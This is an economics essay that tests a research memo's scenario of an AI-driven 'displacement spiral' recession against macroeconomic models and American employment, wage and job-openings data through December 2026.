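He uses artificial light to show that people can have enough of something. Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and nobody wanted 40,000 times as much. A reader replied that use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold, which casts doubt on the example. Imas himself lists air conditioning, foreign travel and video games as things that earlier generations didn't know they would want.

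His first calculation leaves out investment. When he adds it, firms in the economy with the 5% labour share would have to invest more than half of output, up from 15%, to keep production at its old level. If interest rates can't fall far enough to prompt that much investment, output drops to about 37.

Imas concluded in the essay that growth would probably not turn negative, and he was firmer in a later interview, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, when Patel asked him about the memo by name. He said the economy would shrink only if there were a hard limit on what owners want to buy and the money they didn't spend was not invested. Patel found it absurd that people would have AI that powerful and not want to build more data centres. Trammell had already told Imas that such conditions were implausible, and Imas had replied that this was the point of the essay. Imas also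 thought that a quick rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would count as a national emergency and bring a fast government response, as the pandemic did. In the memo, unemployment rises by about six points while Congress is still arguing.

A temporary slump doesn't require a hard limit on how much owners want, though. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, owners always want a little more, yet output still falls if the central bank doesn't act. Imas argues convincingly that AI is unlikely to make an economy permanently poorer, but the memo's scenario requires output to fall for only about a year.

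He also describes a slower route to the same result, from a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In that model, automation lowers young people's wages, so they save less, and the country gradually runs short of capital. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below its starting point. But each step in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, and because the country is short of capital rather than customers, it should give money to people who will save it, not spend it.

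### Chen's stress test

The memo's loop, in which weak sales push firms to automate faster, does appear in a model by Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. Chen works in the electrical engineering department at New York University and published the paper on 11 March. It shares the memo's terms "displacement spiral" and "Ghost GDP", and he describes it as a stress test, not a forecast. In his central equation,

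change in labour share = − direct replacement by AI − β × shortfall in sales + new tasks for people

where β measures how strongly disappointing sales speed up automation. If new tasks appear fast enough, the labour share holds. If they don't, it either settles at a lower level or collapses. Collapse occurs when AI's abilities grow faster than

g* = ((1 − βc) / (βc)) × f × (1 + ρ / (d × f))

where c is workers' propensity to consume, f is how strongly AI progress leads to replacement, d is the share of possible automation that firms have carried out, and ρ is the rate at which new tasks appear.

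Chen's formula for the threshold is unreliable. With his own values (β = 0.3, c = 0.85 and f = 0.15), the threshold is 44% a year before counting any new tasks, and slightly higher with them. His most extreme path has AI improving by 40% a year, which is below the threshold and should be stable, but he presents it as the explosive case. The signs in his proof are also inconsistent with the result, because in the proof stronger feedback from weak sales makes the economy more stable. The three possible outcomes are a sensible way to think about the spiral, but the formula can't show which one the United States is heading for.

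Chen's simulations are less dramatic than the memo's scenario. When AI improves by 20% a year and the government does nothing, consumption falls by 5 to 12%. The lower end of that range matches the recession of 2007 to 2009, but the decline is spread over ten years. Chen also ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. In the typical one, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, while in about 14% demand fell short by more than 30%. Nobody knows how likely each combination of assumptions is, so the similarity between that 14% and the 10 to 15% probability reported for the memo means little.

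Several modelling choices make his results gloomier. Owners in his model spend only 15 cents of each extra dollar, although he cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents. His equations contain no interest rate, so the central bank can't respond. He discusses falling prices as an offsetting force but assumes that lost pay outweighs them. In the simulations, large government payments that begin within six months keep the labour share above 40%, while small ones that begin after more than two years do little.

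Chen does improve on the memo's concept of Ghost GDP by defining it as the growth of output minus the growth of workers' total pay. This difference is positive whenever the labour share falls, which is consistent with national accounting, so the term no longer refers to output that nobody bought.

He also estimates how pay cuts affect loans. A borrower whose income is 1.5 times her loan payments has a 2.1% chance of defaulting in a year. The chance rises to 18% if her income falls by 20%, and to 40% if it falls by 30%. But that borrower already spends two thirds of her income on debt. If the memo's product manager pays $36,000 a year on her mortgage, her income falls from five times her payments to 1.25 times. By Chen's formula, her chance of default rises from almost zero to 13%. That is serious for her bank, but it takes a 75% pay cut. The 13% figure is also too low, because the formula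 counts all of her income as available for the mortgage and she has other living expenses.

### High unemployment in a booming economy

In the year's largest modelling exercise, high unemployment arises without any shortage of spending. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the maker of Claude, published the paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in September. It separates cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers, from other occupations, such as building or driving. In the model, AI can do some of the work in cognitive occupations but none of the work in the others.

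Each scenario depends on what share of all tasks AI can do (m), how often people actually use it for those tasks (d) and how much it raises productivity when they do (a, in logarithms). The gain in the productivity of the whole economy is roughly

0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labour share before AI. In the extreme scenario AI can do half of all tasks, people use it 60% of the time, and it more than doubles productivity. That gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. Output rises by more than this because firms also add a great deal of capital. The scenarios differ in how disruptive AI is as well. In the modest one, half of AI use replaces people and one new task appears for every two that AI takes over. In the extreme one, 90% replaces people and no new tasks appear.

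Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios. The table compares their results with the memo's.

| | Modest, start of 2030 | Substantial, start of 2030 | Extreme, start of 2030 | Citrini Research, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% | – |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | – |
| GDP growth in the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | in recession since 2027 |
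| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 46% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | – |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | – |

In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5% in three and a half years. There is plenty of work elsewhere, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate from American employment records that, in normal times, an unemployed office worker looking for a job outside office work is only 17% as effective at finding one as someone who comes from that kind of work. Their guess for the extreme scenario is 4%, because so many people would be trying to move at once.

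Slow job changes cause this unemployment only if pay also adjusts slowly. In the main version, half of the gap between actual cognitive wages and the level that would keep everyone employed closes in a year. If pay adjusted at once, cognitive wages would end up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, their wages would hold up, but 24% would be unemployed. Unemployment alone is a poor measure of the damage, because the version with the fewest people out of work has by far the largest pay cuts.

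Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6%. That is slightly below the 5% that the median economist in Karger's survey expected for 2030.

### The same labour share in a growing economy

Labour's share of income is nearly the same in the extreme scenario and the memo, but what workers earn is different. In the extreme scenario, workers get 45% of an economy that is a third larger, so their total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. In the memo, they get 46% of a shrinking economy.

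The two also differ on wages outside office work. In the memo, displaced professionals crowd into driving and delivery work and push down wages there. In the extreme scenario, the total pay of cognitive workers falls by 31%, but wages in other occupations rise by 34%. Those wages rise partly because Korinek and colleagues set a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.5. This elasticity measures how readily firms and customers switch to whatever has become cheaper. When AI makes legal work cheap, people buy somewhat more of it and spend much of what they save on things that still need workers. With Fornaro and Wolf's value of 1, that money would go to AI's owners instead. The difficulty of changing jobs also protects wages in other occupations, because few displaced professionals manage to move into them.

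But the extreme scenario isn't evidence that spending would hold up. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates what the economy can produce, but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that it can't produce the displacement spiral, in which layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs. The model therefore assumes the spiral away and doesn't test whether it would happen.

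They also assume a very large amount of investment. By 2030 the extreme scenario has 56% more capital than an economy without AI, a difference worth about two years of GDP. Building that in three and a half years would take more than half of GDP each year, on top of ordinary investment of about a quarter of GDP. In the memo, the largest cloud companies spend between 2 and 3% of GDP a year on data centres. Korinek and colleagues concede that their figure for the supply of capital is higher than past saving would allow, but argue that investors around the world would pay for the computing and that firms can build it within a year or two. If that much construction did take place, the spending on it would make weak demand unlikely.

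Workers do much worse if the supply of capital is less responsive. If it is a third as responsive as the main version assumes, GDP in the extreme scenario is still 21% higher than without AI, but workers' total pay is about 17% lower. Workers also lose when AI is widely used but only moderately better than people. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2% and total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would then take 84% of the economy's gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. These results are closer to what the memo describes for workers, though the economy still grows.

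As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, the timing is a problem for Citrini Research's scenario. The three scenarios start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, so almost all of the difference between them arises after 2027. Even in the extreme scenario, unemployment has barely begun to rise when the memo's recession starts.

A real economy could have both slow job changes and weak spending. Lower interest rates would help with the spending but do little about the slow job changes, which is the problem Cook warned about.

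### Whether AI replaces skilled workers at all

Most of these results require AI to take over skilled work. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, find little sign of that in national data. They treat AI as a separate type of capital, measured by the chips that run it, and estimate how American firms combine it with skilled workers and other equipment. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89. A value below 1 means that when AI gets cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to the skilled workers and equipment used alongside it.

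That is mildly reassuring, but 0.89 is close to 1. The estimate also comes from a period when AI was too small to replace many people, so it can't show what the coding agents of 2026 will do to employment. AI's weight in production was only about 2.4%. The stock of AI capital, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but was still worth less than 5% of the country's buildings and other structures.

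Luduvice and Pinheiro also find that AI could reduce output for a reason unrelated to customers. If firms doubled AI's role in production but its price didn't fall, output would end up 1.9% lower because firms would be relying on something scarce. If the price of AI halved instead, output would rise by about 1%. Both changes together would leave output roughly unchanged.

Their model assumes that firms have enough customers, which matters for policy. When they add a payment of about $12,000 a year to everyone, funded by taxes on AI income and consumption, low-skilled workers gain, but investment in AI stalls and output falls. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of a slump, moving income from owners to workers raises both output and investment, because firms have idle capacity and too few customers.

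## The scenario's dated events compared with American data to December 2026

Economists can use models to show what would cause a slump, but not whether one is coming. The memo is easier to check because Citrini Research dated several of its events to 2026. By December, share prices, economic growth and real wages roughly matched the scenario, but job openings, one of the better early tests, were very different.

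### The events of 2026

| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index, October | Close to 8,000 | 7,728 late in the month |
| Growth in nominal GDP | Middle to high single digits | 6.6% in the year to the second quarter |
| Job openings, October | Below 5.5 million, down 15% on the year | 7.74 million, up 4% on the year |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
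| Demand for office workers | Postings fall sharply in software, finance and consulting in November and December | Openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services |
| ServiceNow, third quarter | Growth in new contract value slows from 23% to 14%; 15% of staff laid off; shares fall 18% | Revenue up 20.5%; slower growth ahead; flat headcount planned; shares fell 24% |
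| Real wages | Fall for most of the year | Down about 0.7% in the year to November |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October | 4.8% in early September |

The share index was within 4% of the memo's peak, according to market figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026). The growth figure comes from Ed Yardeni's newsletter, Yardeni QuickTakes. An ordinary investment boom would produce the same numbers, so neither match is strong evidence for the scenario, whose distinctive claims are about jobs.

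Employers had 7.739 million openings in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). MNI's *US DATA* gives 7.449 million for October 2025. The memo's 15% fall to 5.5 million implies only about 6.5 million openings a year earlier, so its starting figure is also too low. Openings fell close to that level in December 2025, when they were 4% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, the lowest share since at least the start of 2021. Citrini Research published the memo two months later and may have extrapolated from that decline, but openings recovered.

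Citrini Research writes that the unemployment rate "did not blow out" in 2026, but its figures of 5.5 million job openings and 1.7 unemployed people per opening imply about 9.4 million unemployed people, or 5.4% of the labour force. The actual rate in October was 4.1%. The lower actual rate is mild evidence against the scenario, even though the memo's big rise in unemployment comes later.

The mix of job openings also fits the scenario poorly. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Openings in finance, insurance, and professional and business services rose by a combined 270,000, so those in the rest of the economy fell by 56,000. In the scenario, office openings collapse while those in construction, health care and the trades hold steady. Irwin also puts layoffs and discharges at 1% of employment, near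 the historic low, whereas the scenario has a first wave of AI layoffs early in the year.

One month of survey data can mislead, and the rise in openings began from a low level. Earlier in 2026, Quartz reported that openings in professional and business services were at their lowest in more than a decade, apart from the worst months of the pandemic. Openings also don't always lead to hires. Employers hired 5.365 million people in October, 104,000 fewer than in September. Citrini Research was right that hiring would be weak, but wrong to expect openings to collapse and layoffs to spread.

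### ServiceNow, wages and bond yields

ServiceNow's shares fell more on its real results than on the fictional ones. They dropped more than 24% on 29 October, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. Investors were worried by the company's forecast that growth in contracted work soon to become revenue would slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. That is a milder slowdown than the memo's, although the two use different measures. Net profit fell by about 45%. Adjusted profit missed analysts' forecasts mainly because the company earned less interest and had borrowed to buy the security firm Armis.

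The results don't show customers replacing ServiceNow with software of their own. The company raised its 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion, 24/7 Wall St. reports. But AI did affect its hiring. In April its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said ServiceNow would start 2027 with as many employees as it had at the start of 2026, even after adding those from Armis. According to the staffing firm KORE1, he said AI tools had made staff productive enough that the company didn't need to replace people who left. This avoids the layoffs described in the memo but leaves fewer openings for job seekers.

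Of the jobs and pay events in the memo's scenario, the fall in real wages matches the data best. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%. Inflation explains much of this fall, since the same pay rise with 2% inflation would have left workers about 1% better off. In the memo's displacement spiral, weak spending holds prices down, so inflation of 3.7% points to a different cause.

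The 3% rise in pay was still the slowest since May 2021, and average hourly pay may not capture all the pressure on workers. Aaron Terrazas, a former chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Quartz that employers can also cut bonuses and share grants, pay less towards health insurance, or add duties without raising pay. This could matter most for well-paid office workers, who tend to get more of their pay as bonuses, shares and benefits.

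In the memo, bond yields fall until about February 2027, so it is too early to judge this part of the scenario. In early September, the ten-year yield was half a percentage point above the memo's starting level. It would have to fall 1.6 points from there to reach 3.2% by February, which is hard to imagine unless inflation dropped or investors became convinced that a recession was coming.

### What 4.0% unemployment means

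The jobs report for November, published on 4 December, contained evidence for both sides. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000. But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year before.

The unemployment rate is

unemployed / (employed + unemployed)

and the Bureau counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have been looking for it, or are waiting for an employer to recall them. Someone who gives up looking leaves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the rate without anyone having found a job.

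That is close to what happened over the year. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million. These figures imply that about 100,000 fewer people had jobs, so job growth can't explain the fall in unemployment. The separate survey of employers showed some job growth over the year, so it is safest to call employment flat. If the million people who left the labour force had stayed in it without finding work, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6%.

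A country with a shrinking labour force also needs fewer new jobs. Economists call the monthly job growth that keeps unemployment steady the breakeven rate. If the share of adults in the labour force doesn't change, it is roughly

growth in the adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

If the adult population grows by 100,000 a month and 62% of those adults join the labour force, the economy needs about 60,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment at 4%. Falling participation reduces that number. The United States has about 276 million adults outside the armed forces and institutions, so a fall in participation of a tenth of a percentage point over a year shrinks the labour force by about 276,000 people, or about 23,000 a month.

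Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, reports that Dallas Fed researchers estimated that the breakeven rate fell from about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 to 10,000 in July 2025, and averaged −3,000 over the rest of that year. They attributed the drop to lower immigration. Other 2026 estimates range from 20,000 to 50,000. A monthly loss of 6,000 jobs, which in 2023 would have looked like the start of a recession, could therefore be close to normal.

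A low unemployment rate rules out mass layoffs of people who keep looking for work. In the scenario, though, office workers who stopped looking would not count as unemployed because they would have left the labour force, and the product manager who drives for Uber would count as employed. Labour force participation had fallen to 61.8% by November, already half the drop that the median economist in Karger's survey expected by 2030.

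Displaced office workers probably account for little of that drop. Fewer immigrants and more retirements reduce the labour force even if AI has no effect. If large numbers of mid-career professionals had stopped looking for work, the share of people of prime working age with a job should have fallen, but in June it was near its highest level in decades.

Economists still disagreed about whether the labour market was strong. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong" because employers were competing for a shrinking pool of workers. If so, pay growth should have been speeding up, but it was the slowest in five years. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a market with little hiring and little firing, which fits the pay figures better. Her description also fits the share of the unemployed who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks,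 which was 28%, the highest outside a recession since 1950, according to Laura Ullrich of Indeed Hiring Lab.

### Office employment since 2023

Office work has been in a long decline that the totals don't show. Kelly Services' *Need to Know Briefing* (2026) puts white-collar employment in June 2% below its April 2023 peak, while employment in all other sectors had grown by 3.7%. By early 2026, white-collar payrolls had shrunk for 31 months in a row. Terrazas said this had never happened outside a recession in the 70 or 80 years he had looked at.

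The fall in white-collar employment is unusually long but slow, at about 0.6% a year. In the memo's scenario, office jobs fall by about 5% a year, eight times as fast.

The memo claims that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. The United States has now had a fall of that size, and the economy kept growing. But the fall took three years, and much of it came from employers hiring less. Workers who retire and aren't replaced don't suddenly cut their spending for fear of losing their homes. Sudden layoffs could reduce spending more, so this is evidence against the memo's estimate but doesn't disprove it.

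As with the decline in job postings, the job losses began too early for AI to have started them. According to Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), finance, insurance, information and professional services began losing jobs in late 2022. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates from near zero to over 4% in 2022, which made expansion more expensive to finance. Quartz adds erratic trade policy and tighter immigration rules, which made it harder for foreign graduates to get work visas. AI may still have prolonged the decline.

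Insurance is a more interesting case because its decline began later. Carbonaro quotes Daniel Zhao, Glassdoor's chief economist, as saying that employment there had fallen for 13 consecutive months by November. The decline therefore began in November 2025, about when coding agents improved sharply in the memo's account. Insurers employ many people to process documents, and AI is good at that. But the length of the decline doesn't show how many jobs the industry lost or why. Openings in finance and insurance also jumped in October, although banks might account for most of them.

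Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School is more certain that AI is to blame. He told Quartz that AI is already replacing office workers in the United States because their labour is so expensive. He expects new products and services to create jobs later, though possibly not for years. He suggests watching graduates of leading business schools for early signs. At Duke University, 21% of those looking for work were still searching three months after graduation in 2025, up from 5% in 2019. At Georgetown the figure rose from 8% to 25%, and at Michigan from 4% to 15%.

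These increases are large and affect the kind of people the memo is about, but AI didn't necessarily cause them. Consulting firms and technology companies, which are major employers of such graduates, had hired heavily during the pandemic. Terrazas thought the evidence showed "modest rather than tectonic shifts" and did not yet prove that AI was responsible.

### Studies of exposed workers

Economists compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect little, to separate the effect of AI from those of interest rates and the other causes. If AI were replacing people, the first group should do worse.

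Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how the mix of occupations across the whole economy changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely moved, and the unemployed did not increasingly come from exposed jobs. The mix changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

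This method would easily detect the outcome in the memo. If half of all workers have white-collar jobs and 10.2 million of those jobs disappear, the white-collar share of employment falls from 50% to 46.7%. The researchers write that their approach might miss a small, early disruption but would detect a large one.

The study's main weakness as a test of the scenario is that its 33 months ended in August 2025, before the late-2025 coding agents with which the memo's story begins. The study is good evidence that chatbots did not displace many people in their first three years, but Citrini Research never claimed that they had. The researchers also warned that firms could do more damage by redesigning whole processes than by giving chatbots to employees. Some firms were already moving that way. When businesses connected Claude directly to their own software, 77% of the tasks they gave it were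 for automation, whereas about half of ordinary chatbot use helped people do their own work.

A Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, published in August 2025, used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers. It found that after late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

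Interest rates are a weaker explanation here, because the economists compared jobs within the same firms, which removes any effect of high borrowing costs that all of a firm's staff share. But a software company short of money might cancel new projects first, and with them the junior programmers it would have hired. Technology firms that had taken on too many graduates in 2021 would produce a similar pattern. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the decline began when AI tools still made frequent mistakes. The researchers at Yale and Brookings accept that AI may be hurting young workers, but note that a weak labour market might be hurting the same people.

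Even if AI caused the whole decline, the number of jobs lost would be small. If 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, a 13% loss would be about 310,000 jobs, or 3% of the losses in the scenario. That is too few to show up clearly in the national mix of occupations, so the Stanford and Yale results could both be right.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, used more recent data. He measured exposure by how people use Claude, and compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates with workers whose jobs contain few. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that, by July 2026, unemployment had not risen more among the more exposed workers than among the less exposed. High interest rates or tariffs could hide a large difference between the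 groups only if they hit the less exposed workers harder, so this is useful evidence that AI had not yet caused widespread unemployment.

McCrory's explanation is that AI has "stubbornly jagged" abilities. It is very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. Claude handles some tasks in many occupations, but it does not handle every task in any occupation the Labor Department lists. People who know their subject also get better results from it and recover more easily when it makes a mistake. This is a good reason to expect that few occupations will vanish. But the number of people in each one could still fall, because a firm can give half of everyone's tasks to AI and employ fewer people to do the rest.

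Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out graduates who have never had a job, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies unemployed people by their last one. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, as the Stanford study suggests, McCrory's comparison could miss most of the effect. Employers who freeze hiring, as ServiceNow did, add no one to the unemployment figures for exposed occupations, at least at first.

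Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its products don't destroy jobs. But its chief executive had been warning of such job losses, so McCrory's finding didn't suit everyone at the company.

### Faster AI than forecasters expected

Slow progress in AI can't explain why unemployment stayed low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most but predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

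AI companies' revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

Revenue of $100 billion is still less than 1% of American wages, which total about $15.7 trillion if workers receive 56% of a $28 trillion GDP. The scenario's layoffs would require about $510 billion a year of spending on AI at the rate in the memo's example. The two companies' revenue was about a fifth of that, and it included sales abroad and subscriptions for home use. The technology was ahead of schedule, but firms had not yet bought enough of it to replace one office worker in eight.

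Two explanations predict low unemployment in December 2026 and fit McCrory's results, but they imply very different things for 2027. If firms are slow to reorganise, as Rajan and Flight argued, the AI of 2026 could still replace many people after a delay. If AI mostly makes workers more productive and firms want more of what they produce, those layoffs may never come. Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs is probably the best way to distinguish the two, since firms can stop recruiting long before they are ready to dismiss experienced staff.

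### The recession is dated 2027

The 2026 data can show whether AI had begun to displace office workers on the memo's timetable. The scenario's central claim, that large-scale displacement would cause a collapse in spending, remains untested because no such displacement has occurred and the scenario's recession is not yet due.

The first direct test is whether output starts to shrink by the first quarter of 2027, as it must for the memo's recession to arrive on time. In the memo, Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt in April 2027. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI.

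For the unemployment rate to reach 10.2% by June 2028, it would have to rise by 6.2 percentage points in 19 months. That would add about 10.5 million unemployed Americans, or 550,000 a month. The rate rose by 5 points in the 22 months from December 2007 to October 2009, during and after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed expect the rate to average 4.3% in 2027.

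The memo's timetable could be wrong while its mechanism is right. If openings for office workers fell sharply in 2027 and layoffs followed, the recession might arrive a year or two late.
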